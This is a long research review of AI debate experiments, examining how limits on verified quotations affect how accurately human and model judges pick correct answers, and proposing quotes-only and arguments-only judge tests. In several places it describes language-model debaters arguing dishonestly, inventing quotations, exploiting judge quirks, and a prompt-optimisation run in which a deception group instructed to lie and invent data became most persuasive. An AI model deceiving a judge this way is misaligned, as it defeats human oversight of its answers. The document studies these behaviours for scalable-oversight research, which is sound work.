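| Study | What the limit covers | Amount per turn | Rounds | Maximum exposure | Reported quotation | Reason given |
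|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotes, within a longer argument limit | 250 characters | Judge decides | 1.8% per round | 3.5% of the story in human debates, 1.7% with GPT-4 | Enough room for a complete argument |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Nothing | No limit | 1 | The whole text | Roughly constant during training, no figure | No sharp rise that called for a limit |
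| Khan and colleagues | Whole turn | 150 words | 3 | 17% | Number and length of quotes, no share of the story | Equal information in debate and consultancy, and judges' preference for long arguments |
| Kenton and colleagues | Whole turn | 150 words | 3 | 17% on QuALITY | None | Judges' preference for long arguments |
| *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* | Whole turn | 150 words | 2 | 16% of an average article | None | Same two reasons as Khan and colleagues |

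The percentages for the three word limits are based on two assumptions: a token is about 0.75 words, and debaters use every permitted word for new verified quotes. No real debate would come near these maximums, because a turn made entirely of quotations contains no argument, but the maximums show how much looser a word limit is than a quote budget. Three rounds under the New York University budget could reveal at most 5.4% of an average story, less than a third of what the 150-word limit allows.

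Only Michael and colleagues report what share of the story judges saw. For the other studies, readers can work out the most that debaters could have quoted, but not the amount they actually quoted.

### Where the 150-word limit comes from

Khan and colleagues allow each of the two debaters 150 words per turn and a consultant 300, so three rounds of either format contain at most 900 words. They ran seven smaller experiments before their main one with human judges, and enforced no word limit in the first four. In the sixth, they gave consultants twice as many words as debaters for the first time, to check that debate wasn't doing better just because its transcripts were longer.

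The word limit comes from the test in which Claude sometimes overshot its target length, while GPT-4-Turbo kept much closer to it. The researchers then asked debaters for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. A narrower range would have excluded more of Claude's arguments. The limit therefore reflects how accurately the models of late 2023 could hit a word count, and has little to do with how much evidence a question about a story needs.

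In the main experiment, the program generates 48 arguments for each of a debater's turns to get 16 of an acceptable length. GPT-4-Turbo then picks the one it rates most persuasive.

Debaters can quote as much as they like within the 150 words. They are instructed to support their points with direct quotes and to point out when the opponent has offered none, so a debater who doesn't quote risks criticism.

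The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or 5,250 words at 0.75 words per token:

Maximum exposure = 3 × 2 × 150 ÷ 5,250 = 17%

The result depends only slightly on the assumed number of words per token. The maximum is 18% at 0.7 words per token and 16% at 0.8. It would fall to 11% if every debater kept to the requested 100 words.

One published example gives an idea of how much debaters quote in practice. It shows two of the arguments that a debater wrote for the same turn, about how a story's narrator regards a character called Ildwar Gorb. Quotations make up 22 of the 87 words in the first argument (25%) and 27 of the 84 words in the second (32%). If every turn were about 100 words long and contained a similar share of quotation, the judge would see 150 to 190 words of the story, or 3% to 4%. That is close to the exposure in the New York University debates between people.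 Two arguments on one question are too few to establish an average, but they suggest that actual exposure was far below 17%.

In this example, the argument with less quotation also did better. GPT-4-Turbo gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after reading that argument and 95% after reading the one with more quotation.

### Stronger debaters quoted more

Khan and colleagues compared debaters in a tournament among 20 versions of four language models. Some versions chose the best of several arguments, some revised their arguments after criticism from another model, and some did neither. The researchers gave each version an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on how often it persuaded the judge.

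Within each family of models, the stronger debaters used more verified quotes and tended to choose longer ones. Weaker debaters repeated themselves more and invented more quotations. The researchers counted a quotation as invented if it was more than seven words long and resembled nothing in the story. GPT-4-Turbo had the smallest share of unverified quotes, which the researchers think is probably one reason it beat the other models.

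All these debaters had the same limit of 70 to 150 words. If a debater's quotes become longer and more numerous while the turn stays about the same length, quotations take up more of it. Choosing arguments for persuasiveness therefore seems to have increased the amount of evidence, even though nobody trained the debaters or changed the limit.

This complicates one of the paper's main findings, that judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. Stronger debaters may argue better, but they may also show the judge more of the story. Knowing how much of the story each debater revealed would help separate the two explanations, but the paper gives only the number and length of quotes.

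Human judges also put a lot of weight on quotations. Of the 21 judges, 16 responded to a survey, and 13 of those (81%) said they mostly relied on quotes when deciding. They responded after the fourth of the small experiments, before the researchers enforced any word limit, so the transcripts they had read may have been longer than those in the main experiment. People can also be wrong about what persuaded them. Still, their answers fit the results of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges seemed to benefit more from the extracts than from the arguments.

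Language-model judges needed explicit instructions to treat verified and unverified quotes differently. With the first set of instructions, the judge gave both kinds equal weight. When the researchers changed the labels on one side's quotes from verified to unverified in debates on 150 questions, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same. They then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. After that, accuracy was high when the dishonest side's quotes were labeled unverified and low when the honest side's were.

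Anyone who sets a quote budget should run the same check, because a budget has little effect on a judge who also believes invented quotes.

### How accurate the judges were

In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time in debates, 78% in consultancies and 60% without a transcript. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the figures were 76% for debate, 54% for consultancy and 48% without a transcript. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story.

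These numbers make it possible to estimate how much of the benefit of reading the story debate provides:

Share of the gap closed = (76 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 63%

The judge saw at most 17% of the text, and probably much less, but gained about three fifths of what it would have gained from the full story. The researchers report a similar figure, 60%, on a larger set of 400 questions. But the calculation attributes the whole gain to debate, and some or all of it could come from the quotations.

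For human judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 when judges read a finished transcript, and p = 0.048 when they could also ask questions). The main weakness is that the 953 judgments cover only 47 questions, so a few stories with unusually easy evidence could noticeably affect the results.

The difference between the 88% here and the 84% in the New York University debates doesn't show that a looser limit helps, because the studies also differed in other ways. One used language models as debaters and the other used people, the judges and questions were different, and the judges in New York could stop a debate early.

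### The same limit on different texts

Kenton and colleagues based their instructions on those of Khan's team and kept the limit of 150 words per turn. The debaters were two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. Three of the nine tasks have a text that the judge can't see:

- **QuALITY:** questions about long stories, from the set that Khan and colleagues used.
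- **BoolQ:** yes-or-no questions about short Wikipedia articles, such as whether the cystic duct is the same as the bile duct.
- **GPQA-extractive:** very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The hidden text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

Software checks extracts in much the same way as in the earlier study, but the researchers changed "quote" to "passage" in the instructions. When they asked for a "quote", the models mostly looked for lines that a character had spoken, and they found nothing to extract from articles without characters. Asking for a "passage" solved the problem. The wording of a quotation rule can therefore affect which evidence a debater looks for, even when the amount allowed is the same.

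According to the instructions, a short paragraph and one passage also take up about 100 words. This is only advice, but a model that follows it will probably quote one or two passages per turn, however many the question requires. The paper describes the 150-word limit only as an instruction to the models and doesn't mention a filter like the one Khan's team used to enforce it, so some turns may have been longer.

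A bigger difference is that consultants have the same 150 words per turn as debaters, so the experts can write up to 900 words in three rounds of debate but only 450 in three rounds of consultancy. On the QuALITY stories, judges can see at most about 17% of the text in a debate and 9% in a consultancy. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on the hidden-text tasks, and some of that advantage may come from seeing more of the text.

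Extra quotation can't explain all the results, because debate also beat consultancy on tasks without a hidden text. But those debates still contained up to twice as much argument as consultancy. Doubling the consultant's limit would have removed the problem.

The effect of the limit also depends on the text. The debaters could quote all of a 600-word article and still have 300 of their 900 words left for arguments. Kenton and colleagues add that language models probably already know many of the facts in BoolQ, so the judge may not need the extracts.

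In GPQA-extractive, length hardly matters because the whole text explains why the right answer is right. The honest side may need to quote only one sentence, while the dishonest side has to find support for a wrong answer in the same explanation. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the questions much simpler. A quotation limit that suits a story, where both answers have some apparent support, could be far too generous here.

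Every judge model, even the weakest, Gemma 7B, was most accurate when it read the full text. Gemma 7B was no more accurate with a debate than when it answered the question alone. Under this limit, a debate doesn't replace access to the text, although the result can't show whether the judges needed more quotations or better arguments.

### A 2025 study with shorter articles

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) again limits each turn to 150 words, and limits the whole debate to 600, which leaves room for two rounds. Its method, DebateQD, improves debaters by changing their prompts. It starts with 35 short prompts in seven groups, such as logic, authority and emotional appeal. It tests the prompts against each other in debates, removes the worse half of each group, and has a language model write new versions of the rest. This repeats for 20 generations.

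The researchers score the prompts in two ways. One rewards a prompt for persuading the judge, and the other rewards a pair of prompts for helping the judge find the correct answer. They then test the best prompts on new questions, where the prompts selected for persuasion lose less accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, with a difference of up to 13.94%.

The share of an article that judges could see varied between those combinations. The researchers sorted the QuALITY articles by length and took the shortest first, with no more than one question per article. An article of average length has about 3,870 words, so 600 words are at most 16% of it. For an article half as long, the maximum is 31%. Experiments with three questions would have used only the shortest articles, while those with 100 questions would have needed longer ones as well. Small and large question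 sets therefore also differ in the maximum share of each article that judges could see.

For the wrong answer, the researchers used whichever option came after the correct one in the dataset, rather than the most tempting wrong option. Some of these are probably easy to dismiss, so the honest side would need little evidence against them.

Prompts that encourage quotation should work on almost any article, so they might do well on new questions even if they didn't improve the model's reasoning. This could explain part of the result, but the paper gives no figures for how much each kind of prompt led debaters to quote.

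Verifying quotations would be especially important in this experiment because one of the seven groups is deception, whose starting prompts include instructions to lie and to invent data. In one run, deception overtook logic as the most successful group in the last two generations. The paper's description of its debate rules gives the word limits but doesn't mention a check on quotations, and word limits alone would not stop a debater from inventing them.

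### Monitoring quotation instead of capping it

In his 2023 debates at Anthropic, Radhakrishnan tracked how much the debaters quoted but did not cap it. The debates had one round, and neither debater saw what the other had written, so each had to guess the opponent's best points and answer them in advance. He chose this format because earlier models at Anthropic had often failed to respond to each other or to stay coherent over several rounds.

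The debaters were versions of Claude 2 trained with reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward. The judge, also based on Claude 2, was trained on the correct answers to the training questions. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A naive judge with the same training stayed at about 67%.

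The judge seems to have become better at reading debates. More quotation probably doesn't explain its improvement, because each of the three figures is an average over the same range of debaters, from untrained to fully trained. Unlike in the study by Khan and colleagues, judges didn't become clearly more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

The judge was right 77.7% of the time, which suggests that the debaters did not quote enough to make the answers obvious, even without a limit. If they had quoted most of each story, a capable judge should have done far better. The gain over the naive judge was about 11 percentage points, compared with 28 for GPT-4-Turbo under the 150-word limit, although the models and questions were different.

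Unlike a cap, monitoring lets debaters quote a long conversation when a question depends on it. The experimenter also doesn't have to guess the right limit before seeing any debates. The risk is that a better debater will use the lack of a cap in ways the first debaters did not.

The reward that Radhakrishnan used shows why. It depends on the judge's logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities:

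Reward = logit of the debater's own answer − logit of the other answer

This difference keeps growing after the judge is convinced. Raising the judge's confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases the reward by 2.3, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. The debater is not penalized for quoting more text, so it should keep adding quotes as long as each makes the judge slightly more certain. Training also included a second reward for generally good answers, which might have discouraged very long quotations, but further experiments without it gave similar results.

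A strong honest debater might eventually quote most of the story, and the judge would then be answering from the text itself. A strong dishonest debater might also quote a lot, because a judge who has to read thousands of irrelevant words may overlook the opponent's evidence. Neither happened in Radhakrishnan's 50 training steps with Claude 2, which suggests that quotation stays steady without a limit. But when Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater in 2024, the number of words it quoted nearly doubled, and stronger debaters also quoted more in the study by Khan and colleagues. All three sets of results come from models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about what a current model would do without a limit.

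If the amount did start to rise, the experimenter could subtract a penalty from the reward:

Reward with penalty = reward − price × quoted characters above a threshold

With a penalty of 0.001 for each character over a threshold of 1,200, quoting another 500 characters beyond it adds 0.5. The extra quotation is worthwhile if it raises the judge's confidence from 88% to more than 92%. Unlike a cap, the penalty lets a debater go over the threshold when the evidence is valuable enough. However, introducing the penalty halfway through training changes what the debaters are learning to do, which makes results from before and after the change hard to compare.

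The average amount quoted can also hide debates in which the judge sees much of the text. Suppose that debaters quote 1,200 characters in each of 100 debates about stories as long as Mara's. Later in training, they quote 600 characters in 95 debates and 12,600 in the other five. The average is still 1,200, or 4% of the story, but in five debates the judge sees 42%. Monitoring should therefore track the largest amounts as well as the average, and count each side separately.

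The experimenter should also decide in advance what counts as a sharp rise. Someone who waits to see the results may be reluctant to call an increase a problem if the judge's accuracy has also improved.

A high cap can be combined with monitoring. If debaters in early trials show Mara's judge about 840 characters in total, a limit of 2,400 would rarely affect them, but it would stop a later version of the debaters from revealing more than 8% of the story before anyone noticed.

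## Testing whether the quotations alone give the answer away

To find out whether quotations give away the answer, an experimenter has to remove parts of the debate and see how well judges do with the rest.

### Five judges for the same questions

The test needs judges in five roles. A naive judge sees only the question and the two answers. A quotes-only judge also sees the verified quotes, while an arguments-only judge sees the arguments with the quotes removed. A debate judge sees both the quotes and the arguments. A full-text judge reads the whole story but no debate. One language model can fill all five roles in separate runs. Each person can fill only one role per story, because people remember what they have read.

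| Difference in accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Quotes-only judge − naive judge | What the verified text tells a judge without any argument |
| Arguments-only judge − naive judge | What a judge learns from unverified claims |
| Debate judge − quotes-only judge | What the arguments add to the quotes (below zero if they do harm) |
| Debate judge − arguments-only judge | What the quotes add to the arguments |
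| Full-text judge − debate judge | What the judge still misses |

If quotes-only judges do much better than naive judges, the quotes alone are giving away the answer. If debate judges then do no better than quotes-only judges, the debaters have found useful passages, but their arguments have not measurably improved accuracy.

Accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are and how capable the judge is. The share of the performance gap that a method recovers, calculated earlier for the debates by Khan and colleagues, allows for both:

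Share of gap recovered = (accuracy with the method − naive accuracy) ÷ (full-text accuracy − naive accuracy)

They apply the formula to debate and consultancy, but it works equally well for a quotes-only judge. The formula becomes unreliable when the gap between naive and full-text judges is small. If naive judges score 85% and full-text judges 90%, each point of accuracy is 20% of the gap.

The experimenter can make the quotes-only and arguments-only versions by cutting up finished debates or by running new ones in which debaters may only quote or only argue. Cutting up finished debates shows what the quotes contributed to them, but the remaining arguments refer to missing quotes and often paraphrase them. New debates read more naturally, but debaters who can't explain their quotes will probably choose different ones.

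It also matters whether the quotes-only judge knows who chose each quote. If one side's quotes are all irrelevant, the judge may guess that this side has no case, a clue that comes from the debaters' choices rather than the text. Removing the debaters' names and putting the quotes in story order removes most of that clue. The software that Michael and colleagues built already lists the quotes in story order beside the transcript, so a similar list without names could be all that a quotes-only judge sees.

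### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs the test on 200 questions about stories like Mara's, with these results:

| Judge | Correct answers | Accuracy | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Arguments-only | 120 | 60% | 25% |
| Quotes-only | 148 | 74% | 60% |
| Debate | 156 | 78% | 70% |
| Full-text | 180 | 90% | 100% |

Debate recovers 70% of the gap, but quotes alone recover 60%. An experimenter who had left out the quotes-only and arguments-only judges would have reported only the 70%. Arguments alone recover 25%, so the separate shares add up to 85%. This is more than the 70% for both together because the judge can often answer the same question from either the quotes or the arguments.

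The four-point gain from adding arguments could be the net effect of many changed decisions. Suppose the debate judge corrected 24 of the quotes-only judge's mistakes but got 16 other questions wrong that the quotes-only judge had right. The arguments would then have changed 40 decisions, but a split of 24 to 16 is only weak evidence that they help. If arguments were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time.

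The experimenter can also estimate how many questions leaked. Assume that the quotes either settle a question or leave the judge guessing between two answers:

Leaked share + ½ × (1 − leaked share) = 74%

The leaked share is 48%, or 96 questions. On the other 104, the quotes-only judge would get 52 right by luck. If the arguments did not affect the leaked questions, all 40 changed decisions fall among these 104, and the debate judge gets 60 of them right (52 + 24 − 16). Arguing would then have raised accuracy on these questions from 50% to 58%, a much weaker result than the overall 78% suggests.

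One correct answer from the quotes alone doesn't show that they give the answer away, since a guess is right half the time. If five people answer a question from the quotes alone and all get it right, luck is a poor explanation, because five guesses would all be right only about 3% of the time. Five runs of the same language model are weaker evidence because the model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

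### What happened when debaters could only quote

Khan and colleagues tested whether the quotations alone give the answer away, using GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. They ran debates and consultancies in three versions, in which the experts could only quote, only argue, or do both.

In both debate and consultancy, judges were most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers explain that an expert defending the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotes, and that any free prose makes that expert more persuasive. They kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find such debates more natural to read and use language models in much the same way.

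One interpretation of this result is that the quotes help the judge, while the arguments mostly help the dishonest side. Kenton and colleagues take roughly this view. They conclude that verified quotation contributes more than argument to the judge's accuracy on QuALITY, and they doubt that supervisors of much stronger systems will have a comparable way to verify evidence. The experiments by Parrish's team also suggest this interpretation, since arguments added nothing to the extracts.

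The test by Khan and colleagues may exaggerate the effect. Their ordinary length limit applies to the whole turn, and quotations fill only about a quarter to a third of the turn in their published example. If the quotes-only debaters filled their turns, their judge saw three or four times as much of the story as a judge in an ordinary debate. Quotes alone might then have done better partly because there were more of them. Setting the same separate limit on quotations in both versions would rule this out. The result also comes from a single judge model, and people may be better than it is at using arguments.

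A high quotes-only score could also mean that the debate helps the judge even without the debaters' prose, because choosing quotes against an opponent is already a form of debate. In the original experiment with handwritten digits, the two agents revealed pixels and wrote nothing. If competing leads the honest side to find the sentence that defeats the dishonest side's best evidence, the debate has helped the judge, even if nobody explains the sentence.

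The consultancy results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because quotes alone also worked better than quotes with arguments in consultancy, where there is no opponent. Measuring what an opponent adds would require comparing quotes-only debate with quotes-only consultancy while giving the judge the same amount of text in each.

### Debaters who can only select sentences

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) gives some idea of what selection can do by itself. It describes programs that pick sentences from a passage to support one answer to a question but cannot write anything of their own. Some try every sentence on a judge model and keep the one that most raises the model's confidence in that answer. Others learn to predict which sentences will have that effect.

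The passages come from English exams for Chinese students. In one experiment, people saw a question, its answer options and a single sentence that a program had picked to support one of the options. The table gives the results for RACE, a set of exam questions with four options each.

| What people saw | Chose the right answer when the sentence supported it | Chose a wrong answer when the sentence supported it |
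|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Sentence from the best program | 74.6% | 31.1% |
| Sentence picked by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |

(The row without a sentence shows how often people chose the same answers unprompted.)

Perez and colleagues point out that the best program found strong evidence more than twice as often for right answers as for wrong ones (74.6% against 31.1%). But naive judges, who saw no sentence, already preferred the right answer by more than three to one. Measuring the sentence's effect requires that baseline, and against it the sentence added 22 percentage points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones. Right answers therefore had an advantage, but a smaller one than the direct comparison suggests.

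The advantage was larger on a second set of questions, about dialogues, where the most successful program's sentence added 36 points for right answers and 10 for wrong ones.

Each program worked alone, so these experiments are closer to quotes-only consultancy than to debate. On the RACE questions, a single genuine sentence nearly doubled how often people chose the wrong answer it supported. Verified quotes can therefore mislead people even when nobody adds an argument. In a debate, an opponent would have a reason to quote the sentence that corrects the impression.

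The study also describes programs that compete. In one version, the programs for all the answers add sentences to a shared pool, and each considers the sentences already there. In another, two programs at a time each supply half the evidence. The researchers suggest that competition may produce a more informative selection. They also found that people shown evidence for every option could answer accurately after seeing only about 20% of the passage.

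This supports the idea that quoting for opposite sides can inform a judge without any argument. But 20% is nearly six times the 3.5% that judges saw in the New York University debates, and exam passages are much shorter than QuALITY stories. A good neutral search tool might also find the important sentences. An experimenter could test this by adding a sixth judge, who sees the same amount of text chosen by a neutral assistant. If judges do no better with the debaters' quotes than with the assistant's, competition between the debaters has not improved the selection.

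The study also gives a reason not to rely on a single judge model. On RACE, the programs that learned to predict the judge's reactions persuaded people more often than those that queried the same judge directly (42.0% against 38.4%, averaged over right and wrong answers). The researchers suspect that direct search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the model because of some quirk but looks irrelevant to a person. A quotes-only judge could be swayed in the same way if the debaters chose their quotes to sway that model. Adding people or a different model as a second quotes-only judge is safer.

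### Debate when nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues ran naive, debate and full-text judges, but no quotes-only or arguments-only judges. They also included tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see, such as questions about mathematics, logic or general knowledge. These tasks have no hidden text to quote, so any help the judge gets has to come from argument. Each of the study's nine tasks has 128 questions.

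| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden text | Debate compared with answering alone, text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even where debate helped, it helped less than reading the hidden text did. On a ninth task, with questions about images, debate did not differ significantly from answering alone (p = 0.11).

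The researchers give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained little or nothing from arguments without quotes, but a judge that can work on a question alone starts with a higher score, so it has less to gain.

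A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, raised a related objection to the study by Khan and colleagues. Hidden-passage debates seem to rest on the assumption that the debaters and the judge are equally intelligent and differ only in what they know. If so, a gain in accuracy shows that debate can pass on missing knowledge, but not that it helps a weaker judge follow a stronger debater's reasoning. The commenter suggested having a weaker model judge debates on physics questions and comparing the results with that model's own attempts to solve them.

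Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, agreed that debate needs tests in other fields but defended hidden information as a good arrangement for the models of the time. His team had tried debates without hidden information and failed. When the judge was already good at a task, the transcript mostly added noise, and when the task was too hard, the debaters couldn't make valid arguments either. He didn't consider these failures strong evidence, because the team had spent only a few weeks trying. But he said he would think less of debate if GPT-5 debaters could not help a GPT-4 judge on questions that GPT-5 answers much better, even with nothing hidden from the judge.

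Later studies have come close to this test, with mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the gains in hidden-passage debates come from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better. Their own judges see the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual puzzle, and a stronger model's proposed solution. The model defends its solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The baseline is a defence without a critic.

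The critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, raising the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no significant difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge checks its claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. But no text was hidden from the judges in the successful pairings, so argument can help even when quotations have nothing to reveal. For example, a critic of a computer program can name an input that produces the wrong output, and the judge can work through that case without a quote checker.

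### Choosing questions that one quote cannot settle

Like Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by leaving out questions that need little context. They used the average of the readers' ratings, so a question could pass even if one reader thought a sentence or two was enough. They also hand-checked the questions for their human judges and removed those that make no sense with two options, such as any with the answer "all of the above".

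Whether the quotations give the answer away also depends on the wrong answer. Perez and colleagues first tried their programs on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in the passage. The programs learned to persuade the judge only when they were arguing for the correct answer, because the passages offered no support for any other. The researchers cite an estimate that 5% to 20% of questions in such datasets have only one possible candidate, such as a question that asks "when" about a passage with a single date. In a debate on that question, the dishonest side would have no other date to quote after the honest side quoted the correct one.

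The GPQA-extractive task used by Kenton and colleagues has a similar problem, because its hidden text explains the correct answer. They also pick the wrong answer at random from the remaining options, so it may not be the most tempting one. A high score therefore provides little evidence about arguing. The task is still useful as a comparison, because the study also includes the same science questions without the explanation. The difference in scores between the two versions shows how much judges gain when debaters can quote a text that contains the solution.

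The programs that search for sentences could filter questions more directly than readers' ratings do. Before any debate, a program can show a judge model each sentence of the story separately, with the question and the two answers. If one sentence makes the judge at least 90% confident in the correct answer, that quotation alone may give the answer away. If another sentence makes the judge just as confident in the wrong answer, the question may still be worth keeping, because the judge has to weigh strong evidence on both sides. Mara's letter to her sister would fail this check, while the three scattered clues to the hidden child would probably pass.

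The program should also test pairs of sentences that a debater could quote together. A story of 400 sentences has almost 80,000 pairs, so it makes sense to test only pairs of the sentences that are most persuasive on their own. The experimenter should set the threshold before the main debates. Removing questions afterwards because quotes-only judges answered them correctly would also remove some that those judges had guessed.

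### Judges who already know the answer

A quotes-only judge may answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the quotes. In Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the naive judge, which sees no transcript, scored about 67% on 500 questions. That is about 17 points above guessing, too large a gap to be due to chance. If Radhakrishnan had assumed that this judge could only guess, he would have credited the debates with a gain of about 28 points instead of 11.

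He doesn't identify the source of this advantage. Some of the texts may have been in the judge's training data, or the correct answers may sound more plausible. Training the naive judge on the answers to other questions didn't help it answer new ones, so there was probably no simple pattern left for it to learn. But the model may already have been able to spot likely answers before this training.

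Khan and colleagues include a naive judge partly to detect such prior knowledge, and GPT-4-Turbo's score of 48% gives no sign of it. Their naive human judges scored 60%, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions instead of the 47 used for the main debates. The choice of questions could therefore explain part of the difference between people who saw a debate and people who did not. All the judges in a five-judge test should answer the same questions.

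A naive judge cannot reveal every kind of prior knowledge. A language model trained on the story might not recall it from the question "Why did Mara stay behind?" but might recall the whole plot, including the child, after seeing the line "The ship had five berths, and the captain would not carry a sixth". The naive judge would then score 50% and the quotes-only judge much higher, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the quote had given away the answer.

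Language models can memorize long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. But how much a model memorizes varies widely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. These results concern books, and models may have memorized less of a little-known magazine story from the 1950s. But a model can remember how a story ends without being able to recite it, so tests of word-for-word recall could miss knowledge that matters in a debate.

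As a simple check, the experimenter can give another judge quotations from the story that have the same total character count but are irrelevant to the question, such as descriptions of the weather around Mara's station. If this judge does clearly better than the naive judge, it has probably recognised the story. The experimenter can also ask the judge to name the story or say what happens next.

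If the judge recognises the story, changing the names of characters and places may help, as long as the debaters and the quote checker also use the changed version. The judge could still recognise the plot. Stories written for the experiment and kept off the internet are safer, but writing hundreds of them is expensive.

The 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* has Claude Opus 4.5 debate before people and other models. To account for prior knowledge, the researchers ask each judge to choose an answer and state a confidence before and after the debate, instead of using a separate naive judge. They also arrange for about half of the judges to start with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a false one. This lets them count how many judges the debate corrects and how many it misleads.

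People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Language models that started without an assigned belief were often right before the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). If the initial answers had not been recorded, Claude Sonnet 4's final accuracy of 79% might have looked like a success for debate.

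The judges in that study had no hidden text to recognise. In a hidden-passage experiment, an estimate made before the debate would not reflect anything the judge remembers only after reading a quote. A second estimate, made after the judge has read the quotes but not the arguments, would separate the effect of the quotes from that of the arguments for each judge. The extra question might make judges reluctant to change their minds, so some of them should answer only at the end as a check. A judge given irrelevant quotes would still be needed to tell whether the quotes had supplied the answer or only reminded the judge of it.

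## Recognising a limit that is too tight for the honest side

If quotes-only judges do no better than naive judges, the quotations aren't giving the answers away, but the limit may also be too tight for them to show anything useful. An experimenter who keeps lowering the limit to prevent leakage will get better results on the quotes-only test while leaving the honest side unable to quote enough to support its case.

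A tight limit hurts the honest side most when its evidence is scattered, like the three clues to the hidden child in Mara's story. Claims that something never happens are even harder to support. Suppose the correct answer is that Mara never told the captain about the child. No line in the story says so, and proving it would mean quoting every conversation between them. The honest side has to say in prose that she never tells him and challenge the opponent to quote a line where she does. A tight limit weakens this challenge because the opponent can claim to have run out of room. In consultancy, there is no informed opponent to make such a challenge. Michael and colleagues note that a dishonest consultant can answer a request for opposing evidence by saying that the story contains none.

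Putting a misleading quote back into context can also take far more characters than the quote. If Mara says "I stole it" while rehearsing a play, the dishonest side needs 10 characters to quote her, and the honest side may need 200 to show that she is acting.

### An example with two passages

Suppose the question is who broke the radio at Mara's station. The correct answer is the hidden boy, and the distractor is Mara. In one passage of 180 characters, the boy hides a brass dial in his boot. In another, also 180 characters long but many pages later, the engineer opens the dead radio and finds that its dial is missing. Neither passage identifies the culprit alone. The dishonest side needs only one 90-character sentence, which could be a confession or an offer to take the blame for someone else:

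> "When the ship comes, I will be the one who answers for that radio," Mara told the others.

Each debater may quote up to 250 characters per turn.

| | Honest side | Dishonest side |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | 360 characters | 90 characters |
| After one turn | One passage, with 70 characters unused | The whole sentence, with 160 unused |
| After two turns | Both passages, with 140 unused | The whole sentence, with 410 unused |

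After one turn, the judge has seen what looks like a confession from one side and a mention of a boy with a dial in his boot from the other. A judge who decides at this point will probably choose Mara.

After two turns, the judge can read both passages together. But the honest side's 140 unused characters were split evenly between the turns, and 70 may be too few to quote the lines that show Mara is protecting the boy. The dishonest side had 410 characters for quoting other suspicious remarks.

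The honest side used only 72% of its budget (360 of 500 characters), even though the limit kept it from making its case in the first turn.

### Feature debates

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses mathematically what happens when debaters can reveal only a few facts. In its "feature debates", the world is a list of facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is also a number between 0 and 1 and depends on some of those facts. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

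Both debaters know every fact. They choose their answers, then take turns revealing one fact each for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N* facts. The judge knows in advance how probable each combination of facts is. The judge's final belief is the average answer over all the combinations that fit the revealed facts. Each debater wants that belief to be close to its own answer and far from the opponent's:

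Debater's score = |judge's belief − opponent's answer| − |judge's belief − own answer|

The model leaves out lies because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check the fact in question. A feature debate therefore resembles a debate made up of verified quotes, with *N* allowed per side.

If the answer depends on *N* facts or fewer, debaters who play optimally give the true answer. Either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone, so the opponent can't keep the judge from the truth. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 facts, the error can reach 1, the maximum, and for some questions it averages ½.

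One of the paper's examples depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. A lamp starts off. Four people each have a 50% chance of pressing its switch once, and each press turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. The question is whether the lamp is on at the end.

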